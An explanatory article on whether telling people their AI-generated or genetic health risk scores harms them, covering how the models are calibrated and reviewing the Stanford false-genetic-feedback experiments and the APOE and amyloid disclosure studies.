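# Nocebo-like harms from disclosing AI-generated health risk scores

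## What is a nocebo-like harm from a health risk score?

A health risk score is an estimate, usually a percentage or a category, of a person's chance of a health event within a stated time, such as a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. Doctors have long calculated these scores from a few facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking. AI systems now compute them from a mammogram, a whole medical history or the sensors in a watch, and some results go straight to a person's phone without going through a doctor.

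Disclosure means telling the person their score, and clinician disclosure means telling only their doctor. Although the usual argument for disclosure is that people can act on what they know, some may be worse off for knowing because they worry, change their habits for the worse, or find that doctors, insurers and employers treat them differently. Researchers have mostly studied this with older kinds of results, by telling people whether they carry APOE ε4 (a common gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain) or whether a brain scan or blood test shows raised amyloid (a protein that builds up years before symptoms).

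### How an AI model arrives at a score

Clairity Breast, which estimates breast cancer risk from a screening mammogram, was built in the usual way. RSNA's *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that its developers collected 421,499 old mammograms from 27 facilities in Europe, South America and the United States. Some of the women had developed cancer in the five years after the scan and others had not. In training, the model turns each image into a number, and a procedure compares that number with whether the woman developed cancer. It then adjusts the model's internal settings so that scans from women who later had cancer get higher numbers, without anyone specifying in advance which tissue patterns matter.

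At that stage the output only needs to rank the scans. Developers then calibrate it on a separate set, typically by converting each output level into a probability based on how often cancer followed at that level. In a later test on more than 245,000 mammograms, cancer followed within five years in 5.9% of the group the model rated high (above 3.0%) and in 1.3% of the group it rated average (below 1.7%). A woman's score can also change over time. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* reports that, in a study of 54,014 women, the median score of those who developed cancer rose from 2.1 to 6.6 over about six years, while the median of the others stayed near 2. A woman screened every year may therefore learn a new score each time.

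Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to health records. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Their model, Delphi-2M, takes a person's diagnoses and the age at each one, and predicts the next diagnosis and how long until it occurs. The training data covered 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and 1,256 diagnoses plus death. With that many diseases, nearly everyone will have an above-average risk of at least one.

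The model also learned patterns in how records were kept. It predicts septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection, at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Shmatko and colleagues suspect that some such associations merely reflect which records the Biobank held.

### What calibration does and does not settle

A risk score is calibrated when predicted risk matches observed frequency, so that about 20 in 100 people who get a score of 20% go on to have the event. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised Clairity's model, it required manufacturers of mammogram risk software to show evidence of calibration. They must compare predicted with observed risk across the whole expected range, and separately for important subgroups.

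Calibration is measured across groups, so a model that gave every woman the national average risk would be calibrated on average but useless for telling women apart. Discrimination is a model's ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk people. Researchers measure it with AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who later has the event above a random person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives several AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73 for mammogram models, which means those models rank about two in three such pairs correctly. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives 0.76 to 0.81 on a closely related measure for Mirai, a model tested in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan.

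Two calibrated models can also give the same woman different scores. One uses only her mammogram and groups her with women whose scans look similar. Another adds her family history and so groups her with different women. Both scores can be right for their groups. Shmatko and colleagues write that Delphi-2M's predictions for any one person depend strongly on chance and are consistent with a range of outcomes. When they simulated people's health from age 60 onward, 17% of the predicted diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for predictions based only on age and sex.

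The women whose mammograms trained Clairity's model had never seen a Clairity score, and neither had their doctors. The Biobank volunteers whose data trained Delphi-2M had never seen its forecasts. Each model therefore estimates what happens to people who do not know their score. Disclosing the score to a person may make the forecast too high or too low for them.

### Where people meet these scores

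AI risk scores based on mammograms are now used in routine care. On 30 May 2025, the FDA authorised Clairity's score, a prescription device that estimates the percentage probability of breast cancer within five years. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston can request the score at a routine screening, and a clinician reviews the result, according to *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, added AI scores to its 2026 guidelines. From age 35, a five-year risk of 1.7% or more is now a reason to consider adding MRI or ultrasound to the yearly mammogram and to discuss preventive drugs, according to Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Updates Breast Cancer Guidelines to Include AI-Based Risk Assessment* (2026).

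A category name can hide how small these percentages are. ProFound AI, another commercial mammogram system, labels a two-year risk of 1.6% or more "high", according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Of 1,000 women with a risk of exactly 1.6%, about 984 will not be diagnosed with breast cancer within two years.

Consumer products give people health estimates without a clinician. Apple (2026) announced a daily readiness score from 0 to 10 for its newest watches, and a "Health Age" that compares a user's measurements with their actual age. Thng (2026) writes in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* that Google's watches and bands estimate monthly trends in insulin resistance and blood pressure. The insulin feature uses a model that Google pretrained on data from 5 million users, and Google states in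 the small print that the feature is not for diagnosis. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* that on 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which links its chatbot to wearables, apps and medical records. Landi (2026) reported in *HLTH26* that by November Apple was recruiting 200,000 Americans for a study of how people use conversational health AI.

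Strictly, a readiness score of 4 is not a risk score. It isn't tied to a specific event or period of years, so nobody can check its calibration. But a user can still take it as a forecast about their body and react accordingly.

### From the nocebo effect to nocebo-like harm

A nocebo effect is a worse outcome caused by expecting one, rather than by a drug or disease. In drug trials, for example, some participants who take a tablet with no active ingredient report side effects, such as nausea or headache, that they had heard the real drug might cause. In *The "Are You OK?" Paradox*, O'Brien and Donnell (2026) reviewed 111 publications on nocebo effects and clinical communication. Across the experimental and clinical work, detailed lists of side effects were associated with more reported symptoms, even when exposure to the drug was the same.

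The nocebo effect in a placebo group is the excess of symptoms over what the same people would have felt without the warning. Some would have had headaches anyway and may blame the tablet. Likewise, a nocebo-like harm from a risk score is the harm beyond what the same people would have experienced if they had not been told the score.

O'Brien and Donnell also found that researchers use "nocebo effect", "negative expectancy effect" and several other terms interchangeably, which makes it easy to argue past one another. A risk score adds a complication, since it can hurt people by means that have little to do with what they expect. Nocebo-like harm is the wider term: any worsening that disclosure of a score causes, over and above the person's underlying risk, by whichever route. For a group of people with the same underlying risk, it is a subtraction:

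harm = average outcome if they learn their score − average outcome if they do not

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who all have a true 20% risk of a heart attack over the next ten years, 200 would have one if nobody told them their scores. If telling them raised that number to 220, the nocebo-like harm would be 20 additional heart attacks per 1,000 people, or two percentage points.

Nobody can identify the 20 people whose heart attacks were caused by hearing their score, because their heart attacks look like everyone else's and we can't observe the same person both with and without the score. The definition therefore compares groups, which must start from the same risk. Suppose another 1,000 people are truthfully told that their risk is 5%, and 50 of them have a heart attack. That is 170 fewer than the 220 in the first group, but 150 of the 170 come from the difference in starting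 risk. A researcher who compared people with bad scores to people with good ones would overstate the harm more than eightfold.

A model retrained on data from the people who had learned their scores would raise its estimate for them from 20% to 22%, and would then look accurate. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that it helps to bring about the outcome it forecasts. The outcome in the subtraction can also be something other than the forecast disease, such as a score on a depression questionnaire or a memory test, or the price of a life insurance policy.

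### Three routes from a number to a worse outcome

A risk score could cause harm through expectation and stress, the route closest to that seen in drug trials. A person who learns of a raised risk may expect to fall ill, watch for signs of illness and stay under strain. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, the technology journalist Boxall (2026) gives a mild example. Readings from wearables helped send Boxall to doctors, who found nothing wrong, and Boxall wondered whether the constant data had made small changes too noticeable. If the expectation itself makes the outcome worse, that is a nocebo effect in the strict sense. This is more plausible for symptoms than for arterial disease, because the publications that O'Brien and Donnell reviewed deal most often with pain, which is very different from a heart attack.

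Separately, a score can cause harm by changing behaviour. Someone who treats a 20% risk as certain may give up exercise or stop taking tablets, while someone else may turn to restrictive diets and private scans. Low scores can do harm too. The FDA's list of hazards of mammogram scores includes a patient mistaking a low risk for a negligible one and missing standard screening. She expects nothing bad, so this is not a nocebo effect, but the harm is nocebo-like because learning her score left her worse off.

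Harm through institutional response can occur even if only a clinician sees the score, whereas harm through expectation or changed habits requires the patient to know it. A doctor who reads a score of 1.7% may order an MRI, which can turn up incidental findings and lead to biopsies. Shmatko and colleagues also name insurers as possible users of models like Delphi-2M. They have care planning in mind, but the model makes forecasts for individuals.

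Doctors also speak of a labelling effect, a change in a person's feelings, behaviour or treatment by others that follows from being classed as ill or at risk. All three can change at once. For example, a patient labelled as at risk of heart disease may worry and cancel a walking holiday, while a doctor who sees the label in their file may attribute their next chest pain to the heart.

### Four things that are easy to confuse with it

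Nocebo-like harm from a health risk score is harm caused by being told the score, and it can occur even when the score is accurate. FDA's order for mammogram software lists the risks of falsely high and falsely low scores, inconsistent output, and misreading by doctors or patients. These all involve mistakes, and the order does not list harm to a patient who receives an accurate score, understands it, and is worse off for knowing it.

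A wrong score that frightens someone is hard to classify. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist asked ChatGPT Health to grade a decade of heart data, got an F, and "freaked out and went for a run". The columnist's doctor put the risk of a heart attack very low, and repeated requests brought grades from F to B, a variation that OpenAI said it could not reproduce. The fright was a nocebo-like harm because the columnist would not have felt it without seeing the grade, but a better model would have prevented it. The concept is useful mainly for harms that would occur even with a perfect model.

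A false alarm is a warning that no illness follows. This is the usual result with risk scores, even accurate ones: of 1,000 people with a 20% risk of heart attack, 800 never have one. One hospital set Mirai to flag the top tenth of women by one-year risk, and its own past data suggested about 60 cancers per 1,000 flagged women, according to *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*. One of the other 940 might get clear results from her extra tests, then sleep badly for months and feel unable to face her next screening. The false alarm ends with the clear results, and the distress and avoidance that follow are nocebo-like harm. Without them, she would have had a false alarm but no lasting harm.

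Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have troubled the person. Ordinary screening produces it without any risk score. It is harder to separate from nocebo-like harm when a score prompts an MRI, the MRI shows a tiny tumour that would never have caused harm, and the woman has surgery. She would not have had the surgery if nobody had computed the score, so this is both overdiagnosis and nocebo-like harm by the institutional route. The case also counts as a success for the model, because Clairity's score forecasts a diagnosis as well as the disease itself. If the invented example had used breast cancer diagnoses instead of heart attacks, the 20 extra cases might have been 20 extra discoveries, a mix of harmless tumours and dangerous ones caught early that the count alone could not separate. Subtracting deaths or advanced cancers would be safer.

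The line between harm and ordinary sadness is the least clear of the four. A person who cries on learning of a raised risk of dementia is responding sensibly to true bad news, and few would call that an injury. Sadness counts as nocebo-like harm if it lasts, disrupts sleep or work, or damages health, but no natural threshold separates it from ordinary sadness, so researchers have to choose a questionnaire cutoff in advance. A person who is miserable for a year, then recovers and is glad to have known, is hard to classify. What would have happened without disclosure also differs from person to person. Among the 1,000 people in the invented group, 200 would have learned the bad news eventually, when they had a heart attack, so disclosure moves some of their distress forward. The other 800 would never have had that distress without disclosure.

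### When telling helps

Disclosure also prevents illness, which explains much of the enthusiasm for AI scores. Constance Lehman, the radiologist who heads Clairity, wants women to receive their AI score along with their breast density. AuntMinnie's *Many women interested in AI-based risk assessment for breast cancer* reported a survey in which 80.5% of women were comfortable with an AI assessment, although they strongly preferred to hear the result from their own clinician. Among those at increased risk, 90.3% were interested in extra screening tests. Interest in a test is weaker evidence of benefit than longer survival, but it suggests that many women would act on their score.

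The benefit of disclosing a risk score depends on its actionability, meaning how much can be done to improve the outcome once the score is known. A person at high risk of a heart attack can take a statin. For a disease with no preventive treatment, the gains have to come from planning and peace of mind, so there is less benefit to weigh against any harm.

The subtraction gives only the net effect of disclosure. In the invented group, 20 extra heart attacks could mean that disclosure caused 35 and prevented 15. If it had caused 15 and prevented 60, the group would have had 155 heart attacks instead of 200, a clear overall benefit even though disclosure hurt 15 people. A trial with 200 heart attacks in each arm would show no net effect, but disclosure might still have saved 30 people and harmed 30 others. A clinic that could identify these people beforehand would want to tell only those who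 would benefit.

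## Can being told of a risk change how the body works?

A bad score can upset people or change what they do. It is harder to show that hearing one directly changes breathing, hormones or endurance, because people with bad scores usually already have different bodies from people with good ones. Some researchers get around this by giving out false results at random, so that a later difference between the groups comes from the news or from luck, not from the underlying risk.

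### How the Stanford experiments worked

The best-known study of this kind is *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues, 2018), by psychologists and bioengineers at Stanford University. The researchers advertised for volunteers to help design personalised diets and exercise programmes. They tested saliva from 271 people for a variant of the CREB1 gene considered high-risk for poor exercise capacity, and for a variant of the FTO gene considered high-risk for obesity because carriers may feel less full after eating. Of these people, 116 completed a treadmill experiment about CREB1 and 107 completed a meal experiment about FTO.

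Everyone took the same test twice, about a week apart. Shortly before the second test, each person opened an envelope containing either a "high-risk" or a "protective" result. The researchers had assigned these at random, regardless of the variant each person carried, so some people received their true result and others received the opposite.

People given the bad CREB1 report, on the letterhead of an invented unit called Stanford Genomics, read that they were 70% more likely to develop obesity, heart disease and diabetes, and that they would overheat and tire more easily during exercise. People given the good report read the opposite. Participants had ten minutes to read their report and a pamphlet, then filled in a short questionnaire and took the test. The experimenter revealed the deception at the end of the same visit, so the false belief lasted about an hour.

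In the treadmill experiment, people ran at a fixed speed while the slope increased every two minutes, until they signalled that they could not go on. A machine measured how much air they breathed per minute and the ratio of carbon dioxide breathed out to oxygen taken in, which rises as exercise gets harder. In the meal experiment, people fasted overnight and drank a 480-calorie shake. Nurses took blood before the shake and 15 and 40 minutes after it to measure GLP-1 (a gut hormone that signals fullness) and ghrelin (a hormone that signals hunger).

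The results below compare each group with its own performance a week earlier. The last column compares people by their actual variant, before anyone received any news.

| Outcome | Change after bad news | Change after good news | Real protective variant minus real high-risk variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the treadmill | −22 seconds | +1 second | +56 seconds |
| Peak ratio of carbon dioxide to oxygen | −0.023 | +0.011 | −0.009 |
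| Peak air breathed per minute | −2.1 litres | +0.5 litres | +3.9 litres |
| Rise in GLP-1 in the 15 minutes after the shake (pg/ml) | +2.4 | +17.8 | +2.2 |
| Rise in fullness over the same 15 minutes (seven-point scale) | −0.03 | +0.55 | −0.09 |

Of these figures, only the three treadmill changes after bad news and the two meal changes after good news differ from zero at the usual 5% level. None of the differences between the real variants is significant at that level.

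### Did the runners' bodies change, or their effort?

The 22-second drop was in a test that lasted about 16 minutes. In its own news story, Stanford (2018) reported that these runners did "much worse" and that their lung capacity fell. The lung measure that fell was the peak amount of air they moved per minute, which dropped by about 2%, as did their running time.

Both the breathing results and the running time could come from a decision to stop a little sooner. A runner who gives up 22 seconds earlier misses the hardest part of the climb, so their peak readings will be lower even if their heart, lungs and muscles are working as they did the week before. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley makes a related point about chance in StatsChat's *Placebo genes?* (2019). If one group happens to have a worse day on the treadmill, its gas measurements will be worse too, so they are not much of an independent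 check on the running time.

Between the fourth and sixth minutes, while people were still getting up to speed, the carbon dioxide ratio in the bad-news group rose more slowly than it had a week earlier (p = 0.041). Early stopping doesn't easily explain this, because nobody was close to quitting at that point. But the difference between the good-news and bad-news groups in those minutes was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

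The experimenter, one man who ran all 116 tests, is another possible cause. He did not know beforehand which result each person would get, but by the time they ran, the report was lying open on the table and many people had commented on it. He also urged every runner to continue after their first signal to stop. If he encouraged runners whose reports showed good genes slightly more warmly, even without realizing it, that could account for a good part of the 22 seconds.

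Turnwald and colleagues concluded that perceived risk sometimes had greater effects than actual risk. On the treadmill, this holds for the carbon dioxide ratio but not for running time, where the real variant made more than twice as much difference as the bad news. The estimate of the variant's effect on running time is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7 seconds shorter to two minutes longer. The researchers measured the effect of news by comparing people with themselves and the effect of genes by comparing different people, which is much noisier. The supplement also gives the same estimate and interval for the carbon dioxide ratio under two different comparisons, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

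### A benefit of good news after a meal

In the meal experiment, people who got bad news responded to the shake much as they had the week before. Only the good-news group changed: they felt fuller, and their GLP-1 rose about two and a half times as much as it had at baseline. This is closer to a placebo effect than a nocebo effect. If the effect is real, people who get bad news may miss a benefit, but only if they would otherwise have received good news, and most people who never see a risk score receive neither.

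The size of the GLP-1 effect also depends heavily on the good-news group's baseline. Before the news, GLP-1 rose by about 11.6 pg/ml after the shake in the good-news group and 20.3 in the bad-news group. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. After the news, the rises were 29.3 and 22.7. The good-news group therefore gained 15.4 pg/ml more than the bad-news group relative to baseline, but its rise after the news was only 6.6 pg/ml larger. The variances in the published statistical model give that 6.6 difference a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 18, which includes zero.

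Comparing people with their own baseline usually helps, but it helps very little for GLP-1, because a person's rise on one day barely predicts their rise on the other. The same variances imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two days, compared with about 0.9 for running time. The fullness result has a baseline problem too, because the good-news group started lower and the two groups ended up only 0.2 points apart on the seven-point scale. The treadmill experiment is therefore the better evidence, despite its small effects.

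Ghrelin did not change in either group. Lumley points out that ghrelin was the hormone earlier research had connected to FTO, while the studies the researchers cited did not report differences in GLP-1 for the gene. A belief about a gene need not have the same effects as the gene itself, but a change in ghrelin would have been more convincing than one in GLP-1.

### How much the numbers can bear

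Across the two experiments, Turnwald and colleagues compared the bad-news and good-news groups on ten main outcomes, and six of the differences were significant at the 5% level. If the news had no effect, an average of only 0.5 significant differences would be expected by chance, so multiple testing alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But five of the six p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and none of the six is below 0.005, the threshold under a strict correction for ten tests. That correction is too strict for correlated outcomes such as running time and breathing, but the correlation also makes the six results much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

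Lumley mainly worried that the effects were surprisingly large for such weak evidence, which makes it more likely that chance contributed. In a small study, only the larger differences reach significance, so significant results tend to overstate the true effect. A second experiment of the same size would probably find smaller effects.

Neither experiment included people who received no news, so both measured the gap between bad news and good news rather than nocebo-like harm. Without any news, people might run a little longer the second time because they know what to expect, in which case the bad news shortened their run by more than 22 seconds. They might equally run a little less because the novelty has gone, in which case the bad news caused only part of the 22-second drop.

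### Expectation, worry and a lost sense of control

Three explanations are plausible. People may run worse because they expect to, mistaking ordinary heat and breathlessness for the first signs of the limit described in their report. They may be worried, which itself affects heart rate and breathing. Or they may feel that their genes put the result beyond their control, and so try less hard.

In both of Turnwald and colleagues' experiments, the bad-news group reported feeling more at risk, more worried and less in control just after reading their reports. This confirms that people believed the report, but does not show which feeling mattered, since all three changed together. To separate them, researchers would need a report that raised worry without predicting poor running, or at least evidence that the most worried people lost the most time. The team also collected data on cortisol, a stress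 hormone, and two markers of inflammation, but left those for a later paper.

People's ratings of the run fit an effect of expectation. The good-news group ran for the same total time as the week before, but took 47 seconds longer to rate the run "hard" and 67 seconds longer to say they felt hot. The bad-news group stopped sooner than the week before, but gave these ratings at almost the same times. Expectation may better explain why good news made the run feel easier than why bad news made it shorter, which looks more like giving up.

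Lumley suggested giving people the genetic result about hunger and then putting them on the treadmill, to see whether they respond to a specific expectation or to bad genetic news in general. Nobody seems to have tried exactly that, but a recent German experiment used a similar control.

### Later experiments with false results

For *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) took cheek swabs from 76 healthy volunteers, mostly psychology students, but never analysed them. Some days later, 26 people read that they were genetically very susceptible to stress, and that carriers release more stress hormones and have a larger rise in heart rate. Another 25 read that their susceptibility was low. The remaining 25 read that their susceptibility was low but that they had a high risk of type 2 diabetes. Everyone then gave a speech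 about why they deserved their favourite job and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17, in front of a camera and two unresponsive observers in lab coats.

The stress-risk group was more concerned about its result than the others, averaging 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 in the low-risk group and 1.9 in the diabetes group. It was also more restless than the low-risk group just after the news, and more restless than the diabetes group just after the speech and arithmetic. But the news had no detectable effect on cortisol, heart rate or blood pressure, even though the report had predicted changes in hormones and heart rate.

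This is the closest later test of the physiological claim, and the result went against it. But it is not a repeat of the treadmill experiment, and Vogel and colleagues cite no repeat of either Stanford experiment. The sample could detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones, and only 62 people contributed to the cortisol analysis. The stress-risk group's belief in its supposed vulnerability averaged only 3 out of 5. Even so, the outcomes differ in an important way, because people can decide to stop running but can't decide to release less cortisol. If bad news mainly affects effort, the treadmill and German results are about what one would expect.

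Experiments with false sleep scores are closer to what people get from a watch. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022), Robson, Ellis and Elder asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary for a week. They then emailed each person a score supposedly calculated from the diary, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one. The 46 people whose data they could analyse reported sleeping about as well afterwards as before. The low-score group went from 455 minutes a night to 463, and the high-score group from 460 to 473. Racing thoughts at bedtime did not change either. The volunteers averaged 9.3 on a questionnaire where anything above 5 usually indicates poor sleep, so a low score may have surprised them less than the researchers hoped.

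People who already sleep badly may react differently. Robson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with insomnia who got false bad feedback from a device reported more sleepiness and fatigue, and poorer daytime functioning, than those who got good feedback. These were all self-reports, and the earlier study did not specifically examine the effect on sleep.

The depression studies also find their effects in self-reports. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, gave people a sham genetic test and then a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. According to Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom (2025), in *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, people told they had the gene scored an average of 13.91 out of 63, against 11.09 for those told they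 did not. They also scored higher than people given a false result for high blood pressure, so bad news in general does not explain the difference. The gap persisted even when people watched a short educational video.

The two weeks people were describing were already over when they got the result, so the result could not have made their symptoms in that period worse. It changed how they remembered or described those symptoms, which is a labelling effect and not a change in the illness. This could still matter in practice, because doctors diagnose depression largely from what patients tell them. Information about someone else's genes can distort memory in the same way. Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz (2020), in *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms*, found that both laypeople and practising clinicians remembered a fictional character's mild symptoms as more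 severe if they had read that the character was genetically predisposed.

A separate sham-test experiment, also reviewed by Kaya and colleagues, found that people who believed they had the gene felt less able to manage future bad moods (p = 0.03). In this case a short video on what genes can and cannot do helped, so a brief explanation may restore some of a person's confidence without correcting their memory.

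### From an hour to a lasting effect

The runners in Turnwald and colleagues' experiment had an average age of 25, and the meal group 26. They were healthy and mostly slim, and many had degrees. The researchers explained the experiment to them at the end and did not measure weight, fitness or illness afterwards. For a risk score to cause harm in this way, several other things would have to be true.

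The belief would have to last outside the laboratory. Real scores come with no debriefing, and a woman who has a mammogram each year may be reminded of her risk each time. But people also forget results, doubt them or hear a doctor put them in context, and few are given a pamphlet on how their body will fall short ten minutes before a test of it. *Changes in Physical Activity Following a Genetic-Based Internet-Delivered Personalized Intervention* found no change in physical activity in either direction six months after people were told their real FTO results, and so no sign that bad news made them less active. The trial did not measure hormones or endurance.

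The effect would also have to recur and add up. Someone who runs to exhaustion three times a week and stops 22 seconds early each time loses about an hour of running in a year, which is too little to cause heart disease. For the loss to matter, it would have to grow, or the person would have to start skipping runs, and the harm would then come more from changed behaviour than from any direct effect on the body. The result could also frighten them into training harder.

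The effect of being told of a risk could, in principle, grow over time. Vogel and colleagues draw on a theory in which an expectation gets stronger each time experience seems to confirm it. A runner who reads that they have poor exercise genes and then has a bad run may take the run as proof, and expect less next time. Everyone has years of experience coping with stress, so a single sheet of paper may do little to change how they expect to cope. People have less experience by which to judge claims about an obscure gene or a new AI score, so their beliefs about these might be easier to change.

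Expectation must also be able to affect the outcome. It could plausibly affect effort, pain, fatigue and perhaps some hormones. It is much harder to see how a woman's belief about her mammogram score would make a tumour grow, and none of these experiments tested anything close to that. An effect is more likely with the daily readiness scores on watches, since a person may read one each morning and go for a run an hour later. Robson and colleagues showed people a single score, and they suggest testing repeated feedback next.

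Researchers cannot ethically deceive people for months, so giving participants false results is of little use for studying slow effects. Vogel and colleagues instead cite a study in which people who had learned their real genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease took memory tests about eight months later.

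## Does learning of a raised dementia risk make memory worse?

In the study that Vogel and colleagues cite, older people who knew they carried APOE ε4 recalled much less of a short story than carriers who did not know. The differences were far smaller in two later randomised trials of disclosing Alzheimer's test results. The question is becoming practical because blood tests now give healthy people a figure for their dementia risk. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2026 that cognitively unimpaired people with very high levels of one blood marker, p-tau217, had a 38% risk of cognitive impairment within five years. Someone who learns a figure like that may well take a memory test soon afterwards.

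### What carriers who knew could remember

Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance*, studied 144 cognitively unimpaired volunteers aged 52 to 89. About half had learned their APOE result from a genetic counsellor, on average eight months earlier. An examiner read 114 of the volunteers two short stories of 25 ideas each and asked them to repeat as much as they could, once immediately and once after half an hour. Each idea recalled earned a point, for a maximum of 50 each time. The examiner did not know who carried the higher-risk variant or who had learned their result. The other 30 volunteers did not take the story test because of a mistake by the research team.

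| Group | People who took the story test | Immediate recall | Recall after 30 minutes | Own rating of memory (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who knew | 23 | 22.9 | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| Carriers who did not know | 23 | 31.9 | 28.1 | 31.2 |
| Non-carriers who knew | 30 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 30.5 |
| Non-carriers who did not know | 38 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 27.8 |

Carriers who knew they had the gene scored 9 points lower on immediate recall than carriers who did not know, a gap of 1.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). For recall after 30 minutes, the published gap is 0.80 standard deviations, but the paper's group averages and spreads give about 1.2. Lineweaver and colleagues note that earlier studies found gaps of 0.8 or more between healthy older people and people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable loss of memory or thinking that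 falls short of dementia. Taken at face value, knowing about the gene made as much difference to recall as having mild cognitive impairment.

It is hard to believe that learning of the risk made memory worse, partly because the gap appeared on only one kind of test. The volunteers also copied a complicated line drawing and then redrew it from memory. Carriers who knew their status scored slightly higher on this than carriers who did not (10.6 against 9.7 out of 20), a difference that chance could easily produce.

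Carriers who knew their status also rated their own memory lower than carriers who did not. Non-carriers who knew rated theirs higher than non-carriers who did not, but they did not recall more of the stories.

### Who ended up in each group

Lineweaver and colleagues did not randomly assign people to learn their APOE genotype. Most of the informed group had joined a study of normal ageing whose staff disclosed APOE results to anyone who did not object. The team then assembled an uninformed group of 70 people to match the informed group on age, education, general mental ability and genotype. Of these 70, 39 were healthy volunteers at a research centre that never routinely disclosed results, 16 had joined the ageing study after its staff stopped disclosing them, and 15 had declined to learn theirs.

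Karlawish and Green (2014), in the editorial *Minding the Aging Brain*, point out that people who turn down an offer to learn their dementia risk may be less concerned about their memory. If they also have fewer memory problems, the uninformed group would score better on memory tests even if disclosure had no effect.

The non-carriers' scores fit this suspicion. Non-carriers who knew their result had received good news, yet they scored about 3 points lower than non-carriers who did not know. That gap was not significant by itself, but across all 114 people, those who knew their result scored significantly lower than those who did not. If an unmeasured difference in recruitment lowered the scores of both informed groups equally, subtracting the non-carriers' gap from the carriers' gap would leave about 6 points on immediate recall and 7 on delayed recall, which is still a large difference.

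The other odd result is that carriers who did not know their status had the best recall of the four groups and rated their memory higher than uninformed non-carriers did. Lineweaver and colleagues suspect that their sampling may be the cause. That group had only 23 people, so a few with unusually good memories would make the informed carriers look worse by comparison. The gap between informed carriers and informed non-carriers is smaller, at just under 3 points on both measures.

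The team also compared only scores from after disclosure, so nobody can tell whether any individual's recall fell. Some of the carriers probably had raised amyloid already, and if by chance more of them were in the informed group, that group would have remembered less even without the disclosure.

*Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* (Bemelmans, Tromp and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 14 studies, and this study was the only one that had tested memory. Karlawish and Green had called for a randomised study to check the result, and they later helped run one.

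### Two reports of one randomised trial

The REVEAL-SCAN trial enrolled cognitively unimpaired people aged 65 to 80 who had a parent, sibling or child with Alzheimer's disease. Everyone received an estimate of their dementia risk. The researchers then randomly assigned 315 people either to learn the result of their amyloid scan or to wait six months for it. Of the 84 people with raised amyloid, 41 learned their result and 43 waited.

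Six weeks and six months after disclosure, participants took four tests. They learned and recalled a list of items, recalled a story after a delay, matched symbols to digits under a time limit, and took a short general test of mental ability. The researchers converted each result into standard deviations above or below the average and summed the four into a cognitive composite. One point on the composite could therefore mean a quarter of a standard deviation on every test, or a full standard deviation on one test and none on the others.

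*How knowledge of elevated amyloid impacts neuropsychological performance* (Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues, 2021) reported that learning of raised amyloid "does not change performance on measures of cognition". But *The impact of knowledge of β-amyloid PET scan result* (Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that it lowered scores in the same 84 people. The informed group scored 0.89 points lower at six weeks (95% interval −1.65 to −0.13, p = 0.023) and 0.50 points lower at six months, though that interval (−1.28 to 0.27) includes zero. People without raised amyloid scored about the same whether or not they knew.

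The two analyses estimated slightly different things. In 2021 the team put both visits into one model, which gives a single average difference. When preparing the scores, the team also filled in missing values by statistical estimation and dropped scores more than two standard deviations from the average. In the later report the team estimated the difference at each visit separately. Averaging an early dip with a weaker later one makes the early dip look smaller. Dropping extreme scores could remove the few people whom the news upset most, but it could also remove people who did badly for unrelated reasons.

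The results are more similar than the conclusions. In 2021 the informed group averaged 0.35 and the waiting group 0.84, a difference of about −0.49, in the same direction as the later figure of −0.89. The published intervals for the two groups imply an interval for the difference of roughly −1.2 to 0.2, which includes the later figure. The 2021 report also mentions a weaker practice effect. People usually do better the second time they take a test, and the informed group may have gained less from the repetition without getting worse.

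The difference between −0.89 and −0.50 is small next to the uncertainty in each number, so the trial can't establish that there was a dip that had gone by six months, as the later report might suggest. On recovery, the trial shows only that the gap did not grow.

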